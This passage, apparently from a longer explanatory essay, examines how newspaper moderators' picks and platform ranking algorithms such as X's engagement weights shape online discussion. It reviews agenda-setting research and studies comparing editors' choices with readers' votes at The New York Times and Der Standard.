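# How editors' picks and ranking algorithms set the agenda of online discussion, and whether audiences notice

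## The question and the argument behind it

People who read the news online also comment under articles, post on social platforms, reply to each other and vote on what others have written. Researchers call this user-generated content, and any popular site collects far more of it than one person could read. Editors or software therefore curate it, choosing what to show, in what order and with what emphasis. Media researchers disagree about how much influence curation gives to whoever does it, and about whether readers notice.

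The Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* hosts one of the largest German-language discussion forums. For *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) collected 1.2 million of its comments, written under articles from September and October 2022. Discussions in which moderators had pinned at least one comment to the top averaged 537 comments. About one comment in 200 across the whole collection was pinned, or roughly four per discussion with pins. At 28 words a comment, such a discussion is about 15,000 words long, or an hour's reading.

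Most people will not spend an hour reading the discussion. A reader who stops after ten comments has read the four that moderators chose and six that software placed next. The software sorts comments by newest, oldest, most upvotes or most downvotes, depending on which tab is open. The moderators' picks therefore make up 40% of what this reader has read, though they are less than 1% of the discussion.

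In this example, all 537 comments are on the page, the tabs are visible, and each pinned comment is labelled "Angeheftet" (pinned). Even so, a moderator and a sorting rule together produce the reader's picture of the discussion.

### Comment sections, feeds and ranking algorithms

A comment section is the space under an online article where readers respond to the article and to one another. Comments usually form trees, each with a root comment that addresses the article and replies beneath it.

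A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social platform assembles when a user opens it. Early feeds held only posts from accounts the user had subscribed to. Once platforms added a repost button, a post could travel from follower to follower and reach people who had never heard of its author. Later, platforms began to mix in posts by strangers, which software selects because people with habits similar to the user's have engaged with them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for non-specialists, treats these as separate models (subscription, network and algorithm) and adds that almost every platform combines them. Like a comment section, a feed can be too long to read in full. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order mattered a lot even when the platform left nothing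 out.

A ranking algorithm is the rule software uses to order comments or posts. Even "newest first" is a ranking algorithm, and it helps people who post late or often. Sorting by upvotes helps early comments, which have had more time to collect votes. A long discussion has to appear in some order, so every claim about the effect of one order is a comparison with another.

### The means of curation

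The most direct way to shape a discussion is to remove comments or refuse to publish them. *Der Standard* deleted 2.4% of comments in 2021 for breaking its rules. The New York Times screens comments before they appear and acknowledges on its help page, *The Comments Section*, that "moderation decisions are subjective". It also opens comments on only some articles and regularly closes them on older ones. This is an earlier form of gatekeeping because it determines which subjects readers can discuss there at all.

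Staff can emphasize a reader's comment by marking it as an editors' pick. If they also hold it at the top of the discussion, it is a pinned comment. Moderators at The New York Times choose "NYT Picks" to show the "breadth, depth and diversity" of a conversation, and the site offers them alongside "Reader Picks", the comments that readers recommend most. The paper may also reprint some comments on its homepage, in newsletters or in print.

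Most users never change the default comment order, as Böwing and Gildersleve note, so the choice of default matters much more than the row of tabs suggests. About two thirds of the comments in the *Der Standard* collection are replies, so hiding replies leaves only the comments addressing the article and conceals most of the argument between readers.

Personalisation gives users different selections or orders based on their past behaviour. Two people who open the same *Der Standard* discussion under the same tab at the same moment see the same list. Because personalised feeds already differ between users, people can learn little about whether anyone has intervened by comparing screens.

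Finally, a platform can boost or demote a post, raising or lowering its place without adding or removing anything. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has boosted authors with a blue checkmark, a badge it sells by subscription. The code it released in 2023 multiplied these authors' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies those multipliers. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that in July 2026 X began giving a higher place to replies from people the viewer follows.

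Demotion can reduce a post's reach disproportionately, because when fewer people see a post, fewer people pass it on. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates this with a toy simulation of a network. A 10% cut in each user's chance of seeing a post barely changed its reach, but a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures are specific to the simulation, but a similarly sharp drop could occur wherever posts spread from person to person.

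### How engagement-based ranking works

The large platforms order posts mainly by the clicks, replies, likes or viewing time they expect each post to attract. This is engagement-based ranking. X is the easiest example to follow, because it has published much of its code, and the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Collect candidates. When a user opens the feed, software gathers a pool of posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool at some 1,700 posts in the 2025 version.
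2. Filter. The software drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and, in that version, anything older than 48 hours. Posts from accounts the user has blocked go too.
3. Predict reactions. For each remaining post, a statistical model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, and so on. The description that X (2026) published with its current code lists 15 such actions, among them blocking the author and reporting the post.
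4. Weight and add. The software multiplies each probability by a number that represents how much the platform values that action, then adds up the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights and pull the total down.
5. Adjust and sort. After some corrections, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the posts with the highest totals go to the top, with advertisements in between.

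The fourth step fits in one line. If *p* is the predicted probability of an action and *w* its weight, then

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Two invented posts show what such a cut can do if the other two weights stay the same.

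| | Predicted likes per 1,000 showings | Predicted reposts | Predicted replies | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20 | 4 | 1 | 27.5 | 19 |
| Post B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 13 |

Post B comes first with the old reply weight and post A comes first with the new one, although the posts, the user and the model's predictions are the same. Li and Gao are right to treat predicting a user's reactions as forecasting, and setting the worth of each reaction as a judgement by the platform. In this respect a table of weights resembles an editor's policy on what to pin, except that it applies to every post at once. It can also change overnight. Platforms adjust their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Twitter updated its published table soon after releasing it.

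Other companies use much the same scheme but measure different things. YouTube, for example, ranks largely by how long it expects a person to watch. Models learn from past engagement, which depends partly on what earlier rankings showed people, so a post that attracts reactions may gain visibility and then more reactions. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, say this feedback loop may emerge, and the design alone hardly supports a stronger claim.

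### The argument

The worry that curators hold an unnoticed power over public debate rests on four premises.

1. The order of comments and posts decides which of them people read.
2. What people read changes what they think.
3. What people read also changes what they write.
4. People do not notice the curation.

Conclusion: whoever curates can shift public discourse unseen.

The argument depends on order affecting reading. If it does, curation could shift discourse by changing either what readers think or what they write. Audiences' failure to notice supports only the conclusion that this shift goes unnoticed. Curation that everybody noticed could still shift discourse, though people might then discount it or object to it.

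In this argument, a shift in public discourse means a change in which topics people discuss, which views appear common, or what people write, but not a change in opinion. If a local paper's forum spends a month discussing parking when it would otherwise have discussed schools, discourse has shifted, even if nobody has changed sides on either subject. Agenda-setting theory, which concerns influence over the issues people regard as important, makes the same distinction. An experiment in which a new feed leaves opinions unchanged therefore does not refute the argument's conclusion. The conclusion, if true, is also a weaker claim than one of mass persuasion.

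Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. A useful test of the claim that order determines what people read keeps the comments the same, changes only their positions, and measures which ones people read. Vote counts can't replace that measurement, because a comment at the top may have many upvotes because it is good or because it is at the top. Engineers who train ranking models struggle with the same ambiguity.

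To show that reading changes thinking, researchers have to randomly assign people different selections to read, then ask them which issues matter, what most others believe and what they themselves believe. Surveying the users of different sites cannot show this, because people choose what they read and a personalised feed shows them more of what they already liked. It also matters whether their answers still hold some weeks later.

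Testing the claim about writing requires comparing the text of discussions that differ in what appeared at the top. A discussion may become more polite because its regulars write more politely, or because rude participants left and others joined. Both are shifts in discourse, but only in the first does reading change what a given person writes.

To find out whether audiences notice, researchers have to ask them, or change the order of items and see whether anyone remarks on it. A platform's silence about its methods is not evidence that users are unaware of them. Researchers also have to specify what people failed to notice, since someone may know that software ranks the feed and still miss a particular change to it.

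Even good evidence for every premise would not establish how large the effect is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new order changes what half of all readers see, and that one in fifty of those readers then considers a different issue important. That is one reader in a hundred, which could be negligible or could matter a great deal on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Studies of individual readers may also miss part of the effect, because what people write becomes part of what the software later ranks.

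### Effects, intentions and concealment

Public argument about curation tends to treat three separate claims as one: that curation has effects, that somebody intends them, and that somebody hides them. A newspaper that sorts comments newest first affects what people read, but very likely nobody there meant to favour readers who post in the evening. An editor who pins a thoughtful comment intends an effect and acts openly, although the label on the comment doesn't show which others the editor passed over.

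Facebook's experience shows how far the effects of a ranking change can differ from its intent. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, posts that provoked outrage and division reached more people instead, and Facebook realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. An experiment could have established that effect, but establishing what the company wanted takes internal documents, testimony or code, and even code has limits. Bekavac and Mayer could see in X's 2025 release that an author's verification status still entered the ranking model, but not whether it raised or lowered a post's score.

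All three claims can most easily be true at once when a platform demotes a post. The platform means to reduce the post's reach, it succeeds, and the author has little chance of finding out. Followers may still have the post somewhere in their feeds, and reach varies so much from one post to the next that a poor result looks like bad luck. This variation also leads some users to conclude that a platform has suppressed them when their posts have merely done badly.

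## What agenda-setting means and how well it is supported

Researchers began studying how editors steer public attention decades before newspapers opened comment sections. In the 1940s American social scientists, worried about fascism abroad and the reach of radio at home, looked for evidence that propaganda could change people's political views. They found surprisingly little, as Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) recount in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. Propaganda mostly reinforced people's existing preferences. Researchers later turned to a suspicion the journalist Walter Lippmann had voiced in 1922, that the press may determine which parts of public life people consider important because they cannot observe most of it themselves.

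Researchers call this influence agenda-setting and measure it by comparing two rankings. The media agenda ranks issues by how much coverage they get. The public agenda usually comes from opinion polls that use some version of Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Maxwell McCombs, a founder of this research, stresses that a news organisation can have an agenda in this sense without pursuing one deliberately, because the ranking results from the daily decisions of many journalists.

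### Agenda-setting and related kinds of influence

Suppose the police in a small city record a rise in burglaries. How the local newspaper handles the figures could influence its readers in several ways.

| Term | Meaning | In the burglary example |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeping | Deciding what gets published or shown at all | The editor decides whether to print the police figures |
| Agenda-setting | Influence over which issues people regard as important | After a month of front-page stories, more readers name crime as the city's biggest problem |
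| Attribute agenda-setting | Influence over which aspects of an issue come to mind | The stories dwell on slow police response, and readers mention it first when asked about crime |
| Framing | Presenting an issue so as to suggest a cause, a judgement or a remedy | The paper presents the burglaries as a result of police cuts and leaves out poverty |
| Priming | Changing the standards by which people judge politicians | Readers give crime more weight when they rate the mayor |
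| Persuasion | Changing people's opinions | A reader who opposed street cameras comes to support them |

Gatekeeping is an editor's decision about what to publish. It can happen without agenda-setting, which is an effect on what readers consider important. For example, a newspaper may publish figures that no reader cares about.

Priming can change a person's overall judgment without changing their opinion on any single subject, though it is easy to mistake for persuasion. A reader might give the mayor 3 out of 10 on crime and 8 out of 10 on schools. If both subjects count equally, the mayor's overall rating is 5.5. If a month of burglary stories raises the weight of crime to 80%, the overall rating falls to 4, even though the reader's ratings on crime and schools haven't changed.

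The border between attribute agenda-setting and framing is less clear. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) acknowledge in *Agenda-Setting Research* that studying attributes brings their field closer to the study of framing. One workable distinction is that a researcher can find attributes by counting how often stories mention police response, street lighting or drug addiction, while a frame also connects such aspects into an account of who is to blame and what to do.

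### The Chapel Hill study and the problem of direction

The first empirical test took place in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters, whom they expected to be the most open to campaign news. They asked the voters to name the key issues and compared the answers with the content of the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town. Their paper, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), reports a correlation of 0.97 between the emphasis the media gave to the main issues and the importance voters gave them.

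Luck is a poor explanation for such a close fit, even with only five main issues, because two unrelated rankings of five items would match exactly once in 120 tries. But a single survey can't show what caused the fit, since several explanations would produce the same correlation. Voters may have learned from the news what to worry about. Editors may have printed what they knew their readers were worried about, since newspapers have to sell. Or both may have followed the candidates, whose speeches supplied much of the news and also reached voters in other ways.

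The study also compared news coverage with the concerns of the voters as a group. If 40 voters care only about foreign policy, 30 only about law and order and 30 about other things, the group has a ranking that no individual voter holds. A match between that ranking and the news therefore shows little about how any one person responds to coverage.

Later researchers tried to get around both problems by following issues over time or by estimating what each person had read. Geiß (2022) reviewed the results in *A Matter of Perspective* and found that they depend a good deal on the study's design. Comparisons of whole rankings consistently support agenda-setting, and a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) found strong support for a positive correlation in such comparisons. Studies of individuals often find weaker effects, or effects that appear only under certain conditions.

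To find out how much of this disagreement comes from method, Geiß analysed one body of data in 20 ways. It covered 23 issues at the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017. The most detailed analyses gave each news story a weight for each person interviewed. A story published eight days before the interview counted half, because its effect would have faded. If it also had a poor position, scored at 0.3, in an outlet the person used six days a week, its final weight was

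0.5 × 0.3 × 6/7 ≈ 0.13

against a maximum of 1 for a prominent story the day before, in an outlet the person used daily. All 20 analyses supported the hypothesis that more coverage goes with more public concern. They share the same data, so they do not amount to 20 independent confirmations. In the analyses of individuals, the effect was weaker at the later elections, though the decline was not steady.

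The strength of the relationship also varies between places and people. The University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018) describes a comparison of 16 nations, in which the strength of the relationship was associated with economic development, media freedom, and people's age, education and political ideology.

Interviewing the same people twice, as some of Geiß's analyses did, improves on a single survey, but a real wave of burglaries could still increase both coverage and concern. It is also hard to know what people saw, and Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, warned that people's reports of their own media use can be biased in ways that create false correlations with their opinions. Experiments avoid both problems because the researcher decides who sees what.

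### Altered newscasts

In November 1980 and February 1981, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder brought residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to converted offices at Yale University to watch television news. The participants had answered newspaper advertisements offering $20. On the first day they filled in a questionnaire on national problems. Over the next four days they watched what they believed were recordings of the previous evening's network news, and on the sixth day they answered the questions again.

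The researchers had edited the recordings by inserting real archive stories about a chosen problem into the middle of the broadcast and cutting other stories to make room. In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, spread over the four days, while 15 others saw no defence stories. The group that saw the stories ranked defence sixth of eight national problems at the start and second at the end. In the control group, defence's ranking remained stable.

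The second experiment had three groups of 14 or 15 people, and each saw repeated coverage of a different problem. Pollution rose from fifth to second place among those who saw stories about it, and defence from sixth to fourth. Coverage of inflation had no detectable effect. Participants had already rated its importance at an average of 18.5 out of 20, so their concern had little room to grow.

Viewers who remembered more of the inserted stories did not become more concerned. Those who raised more objections to the stories shifted less, and they tended to know more about politics. Because the researchers did not assign anyone to object, the objections may not have caused the smaller shift, but the result suggests that knowledge gives some protection.

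There was also evidence of priming. In the second experiment, ratings of President Carter's record on defence correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 among viewers of the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. The results of the first experiment were less consistent, and for ratings of Carter's competence the pattern was reversed.

The two experiments had only 72 participants in total, and the researchers measured the effect one day after the last broadcast. People paid to watch the news in a university office may also behave differently from people at home, although participants chatted during the broadcasts and none said afterwards, when asked, that they had suspected the study's real purpose. *News That Matters*, by Iyengar and Kinder, describes a longer series of experiments that varied the order of stories as well as their emphasis. These again found that issues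 with extended coverage became more important to viewers.

### An experiment on the national conversation

King, Schneer and White (2017) report a field experiment in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. Over nearly five years, they persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to cooperate, 33 in the main experiment and the rest in trial runs. Few editors will let outsiders decide what they publish, so the researchers randomised the timing of publication.

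Each round began with a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Two to five outlets volunteered, agreed on a specific subject within that area and each prepared an article. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected the news to be similar, and randomly chose one for the articles to run. The other week served as the control. Because the whole country was in the treatment group one week and the control group the other, it did not matter if an article reached people through friends or other outlets. The researchers completed 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016.

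On the first day after publication, Twitter had about 4,400 more posts about the broad policy area than it would otherwise have had, an increase of 19.4%. The effect then faded and was close to zero by the sixth day. Over the week, there were 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume and an increase of about 10% in the whole week's volume. An average of three additional articles, mostly from outlets that few Americans read, produced this increase.

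The extra posts came from more people taking part, about 3,300 more than usual on the first day, rather than from the same enthusiasts posting more. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did men and women and people in different regions of the country. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved by 2.3 percentage points in the ideological direction of the articles. The articles may have prompted people who already agreed with them to speak up, rather than changing anyone's mind.

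These figures apply to quiet weeks and to articles that could wait, since the design ruled out breaking news. They also reflect the combined effect of publishing and promotion, because the outlets promoted the articles as usual through advertising and email lists. King and colleagues measured public discussion, not the public agenda, and a person can post about immigration without regarding it as the country's most important problem. But discussion is arguably the better measure of whether curators can shift discourse.

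The New Haven experiments of 1980 and 1981 replaced some stories with others, and the Twitter study added articles that would not have appeared that week. Both are good evidence that a change in what people read can change what they consider important or talk about. Neither tested order on its own, so they do not show that moving the same items up or down a page would have the same effect.

A more recent set of experiments helps separate these effects from persuasion. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. Readers who opted in browsed a copy of the homepage on which the researchers controlled one news item. Some read, correctly, that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others read that it had risen. When asked afterwards, 68.5% of those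 who saw the true story said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. The researchers corrected the false story immediately after the questions.

Yet the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark and had the same views on facial recognition in public places. Three other experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, gave much the same result. The four experiments had more than 15,000 participants in total. Showing people one short item and questioning them immediately afterwards is a weak test of persuasion, and Anand and colleagues did not ask which issues mattered most. But news evidently can change what people believe about the world without changing their opinions on policy, at least in the short term.

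### When the items are readers' own posts

All of this evidence concerns journalists' work. An editor who curates comments can influence the discussion only by choosing among those readers have already written, but that choice can still change which aspect of an issue is most prominent. Suppose the burglary story draws 500 comments, and 20 of them mention street lighting. An editor who pins four of those 20 has made lighting the most prominent aspect of the issue.

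In a comment section, the article sets the subject, so the editor mainly influences which aspects of it get attention, which is called attribute agenda-setting. A feed has no fixed subject, so the ranking software also affects which issues get attention, for example when it fills the feed with posts about burglary and leaves out posts about schools.

Most readers know that journalists choose what goes on a front page, whereas the top comments in a discussion seem to show what the public thinks. Those comments may therefore suggest both that street lighting matters and that other people in the city think so. Readers might be less guarded about a neighbour's comment than a reporter's article, or they might dismiss the comment because anyone can post one. Anand and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they put the crime story in the advertising column, under the name of an unknown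 website they had invented, the gap between the true and false versions was still 23.7 percentage points, compared with 33.3 for the site's own news, so the story kept most of its influence even under a source with no reputation. However, they tested an advertisement that looked like news rather than a comment, and the question they asked was about a fact.

Personalisation changes the theory more deeply. Chapel Hill's voters shared a small set of newspapers and broadcasts, so it made sense to speak of one media agenda. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) list the rise of common mass media channels among the social changes that may explain the strong effects found in studies of that era, and they expected a new period of unsettled findings. On a personalised platform, half the users might see mainly posts about burglary and the other half mainly posts about schools. A poll of all users would then rank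 crime and education high, closely matching the platform's total output, even though hardly any user had seen many posts about both.

Feeds also make it harder to tell cause from effect, because people who already worry about crime will see more posts about it even if the feed doesn't influence them. But researchers who randomly assigned feeds to users on X found that the feed shifted users' priorities.

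Surges of attention on platforms are also brief, usually lasting a few hours or days, according to Di Marco and colleagues, although they can have lasting effects on what users perceive as important. A poll taken every few months would miss many of these surges.

A platform can set an agenda without anyone intending it to, as McCombs described in newsrooms. If posts about burglary draw more replies than posts about schools, engagement-based ranking makes burglary more prominent.

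### Whether audiences now set the media's agenda

In the theory described so far, the media influence the public, but some researchers think the internet has weakened or reversed this influence. The response to George Floyd's killing is an example of the public influencing the press. In May 2020 Darnella Frazier, who was 17, filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing Floyd and posted the video on Facebook. The police had described the death as a medical incident. Zhang (2021), in *What I tweet is not what I think*, says that news organisations had to follow up because so many people shared the video, and that coverage of racism increased over the following year.

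Established newspapers also follow other outlets. Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, examined American online news from 2015 and found that outlets largely shared an agenda and influenced one another. The New York Times and The Washington Post were more likely to follow the agendas of partisan websites than to set them. This is evidence against the power of elite editors, but it doesn't show that ordinary readers have gained the power those editors lost.

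Zhang tested whether the media and the public influenced each other around the 2020 presidential election, using a survey of 854 people, their tweets, and the headlines and tweets of 27 major news outlets, sorted into 19 issues. The method, a Granger test, checks whether knowing how much one side talked about an issue yesterday improves a forecast of how much the other will talk about it today. Influence ran both ways but was stronger from media to public. Forecasting is weaker evidence than an experiment, since the press may react faster than the public to the same event. King and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem, but it tested only the effect of news on posts.

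Zhang also found that the issues people tweeted about differed from those they called important in the survey. Journalists monitor social media to gauge public opinion and quote posts to represent it, so they may misjudge what the public cares about even if the platform shows every post in chronological order. If they read a ranked feed, the platform's ranking also affects their stories, which can reach people who have never used the app.

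Editors no longer set the agenda alone, as the objection says, but this does not mean that audiences have taken over from them. Some of the influence that appears to come from the public may come from whoever orders the public's posts. Many people clearly chose to pass on Frazier's video, but it is much harder to establish how many saw it because a friend had shared it and how many because software had moved it up their feeds.

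## What editors pick and how it differs from what readers prefer

Editors' picks are easier to study than ranked feeds, because each pick is labelled and the comments editors passed over usually stay on the page. Researchers can compare the two groups to infer what editors favour, and can also compare the picks with readers' votes. If editors mostly highlight comments that readers would have voted to the top anyway, picking gives them little extra influence. The best evidence comes from The New York Times and *Der Standard*, which choose and display their picks differently.

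### Who picks, and from what

At The New York Times, a team of 10 to 15 moderators screens comments and chooses the NYT Picks. For *Reporting the Community Beat*, McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues (2021) interviewed five of these moderators, who described themselves as lifelong journalists, and two people who run discussions for the paper's education site. Most articles accept comments for about 24 hours. A moderator starting a shift reads the article (on a busy day, perhaps only the first three paragraphs), checks which comments readers have flagged or recommended, and looks for comments to highlight. In a discussion of 500 comments, the team aims for 15 to 25 picks. Both root comments and replies are eligible, and each pick gets a badge and appears under a separate tab.

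The moderators look for comments that add something the article lacks. During the California wildfires, they noticed a comment from the director of a historical society in Australia, who explained how archivists prepare for an evacuation. They often publish several picks at once, because a single pick can look like an endorsement. They also try not to pick comments that are already Reader Picks.

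The newspaper treats its moderation guidelines as confidential and did not let McInnis and colleagues see them, so their account relies on what a few volunteers from the team said about their own work.

*Der Standard* lets more people pin comments: the article's author, the staff who manage the forum, and a small number of volunteers called community guides. They can pin only root comments, which excludes about two thirds of the discussion. Böwing and Gildersleve treat the pins as evidence of journalists' preferences, but their analysis doesn't separate the three groups, so some of those preferences may be the volunteers'. The newspaper declined their interview requests, so they inferred its criteria from the pinned comments.

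### What editors favour

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing in journalism, identified 12 criteria that moderators use to select good comments in *Picking the NYT Picks* (2015). In a talk on the study, published by the International Symposium on Online Journalism (2017), Diakopoulos mentioned argument quality, readability, thoughtfulness, relevance, fairness, novelty, entertainment value and personal experience. An editor could apply all eight without considering which side a comment takes, although people may well find an argument better when they agree with it.

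Later researchers looked for traces of such criteria in much larger collections. For *Making the Pick*, He, Gu and colleagues (2024) gathered 80,524 New York Times articles from 2019 and 1.2 million comments. They analyzed only the 5,488 articles that had picks. Of the 615,087 comments on those articles, 19,727 (about 3.2%) were picks, which fits the moderators' description of 15 to 25 in 500.

He and colleagues compared the picks with popular comments that were not picked, defined as those with at least ten recommendations or three replies, and with comments that got no reaction. Software scored each comment on its similarity to a summary of the article, its emotional tone and its toxicity (how rude and hostile it was).

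| Share of comments that were | Editors' picks | Popular, not picked | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 words long | 77% | 57% | 40% |
| Close in content to the article | 51% | 40% | 36% |
| Strongly positive | 15% | 10% | 6% |
| Strongly negative | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| More toxic than not (0.5 or above on a scale of 0 to 1) | 1.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that picks are longer, more relevant, more positive and less toxic than other comments. The differences in length and relevance are clear. The claim about positivity is incomplete, since picks were also more likely to be strongly negative. Length may explain some of this, because the software adds up emotional words and long comments have room for more. The gap in toxicity is small in absolute terms, probably because moderators had already rejected the worst comments.

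Even together, such features are a weak guide to any particular choice. He and colleagues trained a simple model to tell picks from popular comments using 118 measures of vocabulary and style. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of an editor's choice must depend on something else, perhaps what the comment says.

The picks also differed between sections of the newspaper. In The Upshot, which covers politics and policy through data, 43% of the picks had at least 100 words, compared with 25% in the New York regional section. Picks were most closely related to the article in the sports section and least closely related in the opinion section. In the arts section, 25% of picks were strongly positive, compared with 9% in world news. He and colleagues attribute these differences to editors' criteria, but the section figures cover only the picks. People may write more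 cheerfully about a film than about a war, so editors with identical tastes could still produce this pattern.

### The comment gap

The comment gap is the difference between the comments editors choose and the ones readers vote for. Researchers compare a list of each and calculate the overlap by dividing the number of comments on both lists by the number on at least one. The gap is the percentage that doesn't overlap. If editors pin four comments and three of them are among the four with the most upvotes, the lists share three of five different comments, so the overlap is 60% and the gap is 40%.

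*The Comment Gap* (Juarez Miro, 2022) compared all 563 NYT Picks under 40 New York Times articles about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 Supreme Court nomination with the ten most recommended comments under each article. Only 17.2% of the comments were on both lists. At *Der Standard*, Böwing and Gildersleve studied 5,874 articles, 1,511 of which had discussions with pinned comments. In those discussions, the pinned comments and the most upvoted ones overlapped by 59.5% on average, or 54.8% when the comments were ranked by upvotes minus downvotes.

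Differences between the studies widen the gap between the Austrian and American figures, so it doesn't show that Austrian editors are much closer to their readers than American ones. Böwing and Gildersleve compared lists of equal length, which made a perfect match possible. With Juarez Miro's unequal lists, the overlap could not have exceeded 71% (400 out of 563), even if all 400 of the readers' favourites had been NYT Picks. The American study also covered a single bitter controversy, while the Austrian one covered two months of news on every subject.

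The moderators also tend to avoid comments that are already Reader Picks, so as not to show the same comment twice. Where they succeed, this partly explains a low overlap, and they may like many of the comments they leave to the readers' list. They evidently don't always succeed, because Juarez Miro also counted how many of the three most recommended comments under each article were NYT Picks, and found that it was all three in 11 articles, two in six, one in 12 and none in 11. That makes 57 out of 120, or nearly half, so editors and readers agreed far more about the most popular comments than the figure of 17.2% suggests.

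At *Der Standard*, the bias runs the other way, because a place at the top can attract votes. In a model that controlled for a comment's age, replies and other features, pinned comments had about seven times as many upvotes as unpinned ones. Pinning may cause some of this difference, and some may arise because moderators notice comments that already have many votes. Separating the two would require knowing when each vote and each pin occurred. Either process would make the lists more alike than the two groups' independent tastes would, so Böwing and Gildersleve call their gap of 40.5% a minimum.

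The lists may also overlap because moderators mostly pin early comments, which have had the most time to collect votes. However, a gap of 40.5% amounts to only about one different choice in a discussion with four pins.

### What readers reward

Böwing and Gildersleve used regression to estimate how pins and votes vary with each feature when the others stay the same. The table converts some of their results into percentages. Every row except the one on "you" shows the change that goes with an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much comments typically differ in that feature. Followers and time are on a logarithmic scale.

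| Feature of the comment | Odds of a pin | Upvotes | Downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +73% | +17% | +21% |
| Harder to read | +14% | +5% | +8% |
| More positive | +15% | −2% | −6% |
| Author has more followers | +11% | +9% | −8% |
| Addresses someone as "you" | +24% | +7% | +33% |
| Posted later | −70% | −22% | −24% |

Vocabulary has the largest effect of any feature of the text itself, a 73% increase in the odds of being pinned. But moderators pinned only about 1.6% of the root comments, so that increase would raise the share to about 2.7%.

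Comments with a more varied vocabulary had a slightly worse balance of upvotes to downvotes, which Böwing and Gildersleve interpret as readers preferring simpler comments. Comments with a varied vocabulary still got more upvotes than others, so a forum that ranked by upvotes alone would favour them, as moderators do, but less strongly.

The same distinction may partly explain why the two newspapers' readers seem to differ. Juarez Miro found that New York Times readers rewarded direct and confrontational comments, whereas editors preferred conciliatory and articulate ones. Böwing and Gildersleve found that *Der Standard*'s readers dislike comments that address someone directly. But New York Times readers can only recommend a comment, not vote against it. At *Der Standard*, comments that used "you" attracted 7% more upvotes and 33% more downvotes. If the site had only upvotes, its readers would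 also seem to approve of these comments.

A much larger sample supports the finding that American readers reward confrontation. Muddiman and Stroud (2016), in the Center for Media Engagement's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments*, examined every comment readers submitted to The New York Times between October 2007 and August 2013. A comment that referred to the political right received 3.4 more recommendations than one that did not. A comment that also contained a word such as "bigot" or "liar" received 7.0 more than one with neither the reference nor such a word. Moderators' most consistent preferences, by contrast, were for long comments and for comments without profanity.

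### Which articles accept comments

Moderators can pick comments only under articles that accept them. The New York Times long limited how many articles did, because its team could read only a limited number of comments, according to the University of Maryland's *CommentIQ*. In June 2017 the Times introduced software, developed with Google's offshoot Jigsaw, that estimates how likely its moderators would be to reject a comment. Moderators now see comments sorted by this estimate and check samples from different parts of the range before deciding what to publish.

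Rajadesingan (2026), in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, compared a newspaper's articles from a 12-month period before it adopted AI-assisted moderation with those from the same calendar months four years later. Of the 79,824 articles, 8,850 covered social issues such as abortion and gun rights. Rajadesingan expected the newspaper to open fewer of these to comments because discussion of such issues is often hostile, but it opened more in both periods.

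| Estimated share of articles open to comments | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Social issues | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Other subjects | 8.8% | 24.8% |

The odds that an article was open to comments rose 2.7 times for social issues and 3.4 times for other subjects. Rajadesingan finds the smaller increase concerning because political discussion exposes people to other views. In percentage points, however, the increases were nearly equal, at 15 for social issues and 16 for other subjects. The biggest gains came in sections such as crosswords, property, cars, films and theatre, many of which had allowed few comments before and so had the most room to grow. Gains in national and world news were roughly average.

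The software may not have caused any of this. The newspaper was also gaining subscribers quickly, and American politics changed a good deal between the two periods. Rajadesingan had no comparable newspaper without the software as a control and describes the evidence as correlational.

Most articles had no comments for editors to pick or readers to recommend, because only 24% of the whole sample was open to comments. That figure is hard to reconcile with McInnis and colleagues' statement that the newspaper enabled comments on almost all articles in 2017.

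### From a preference for style to a slant in opinion

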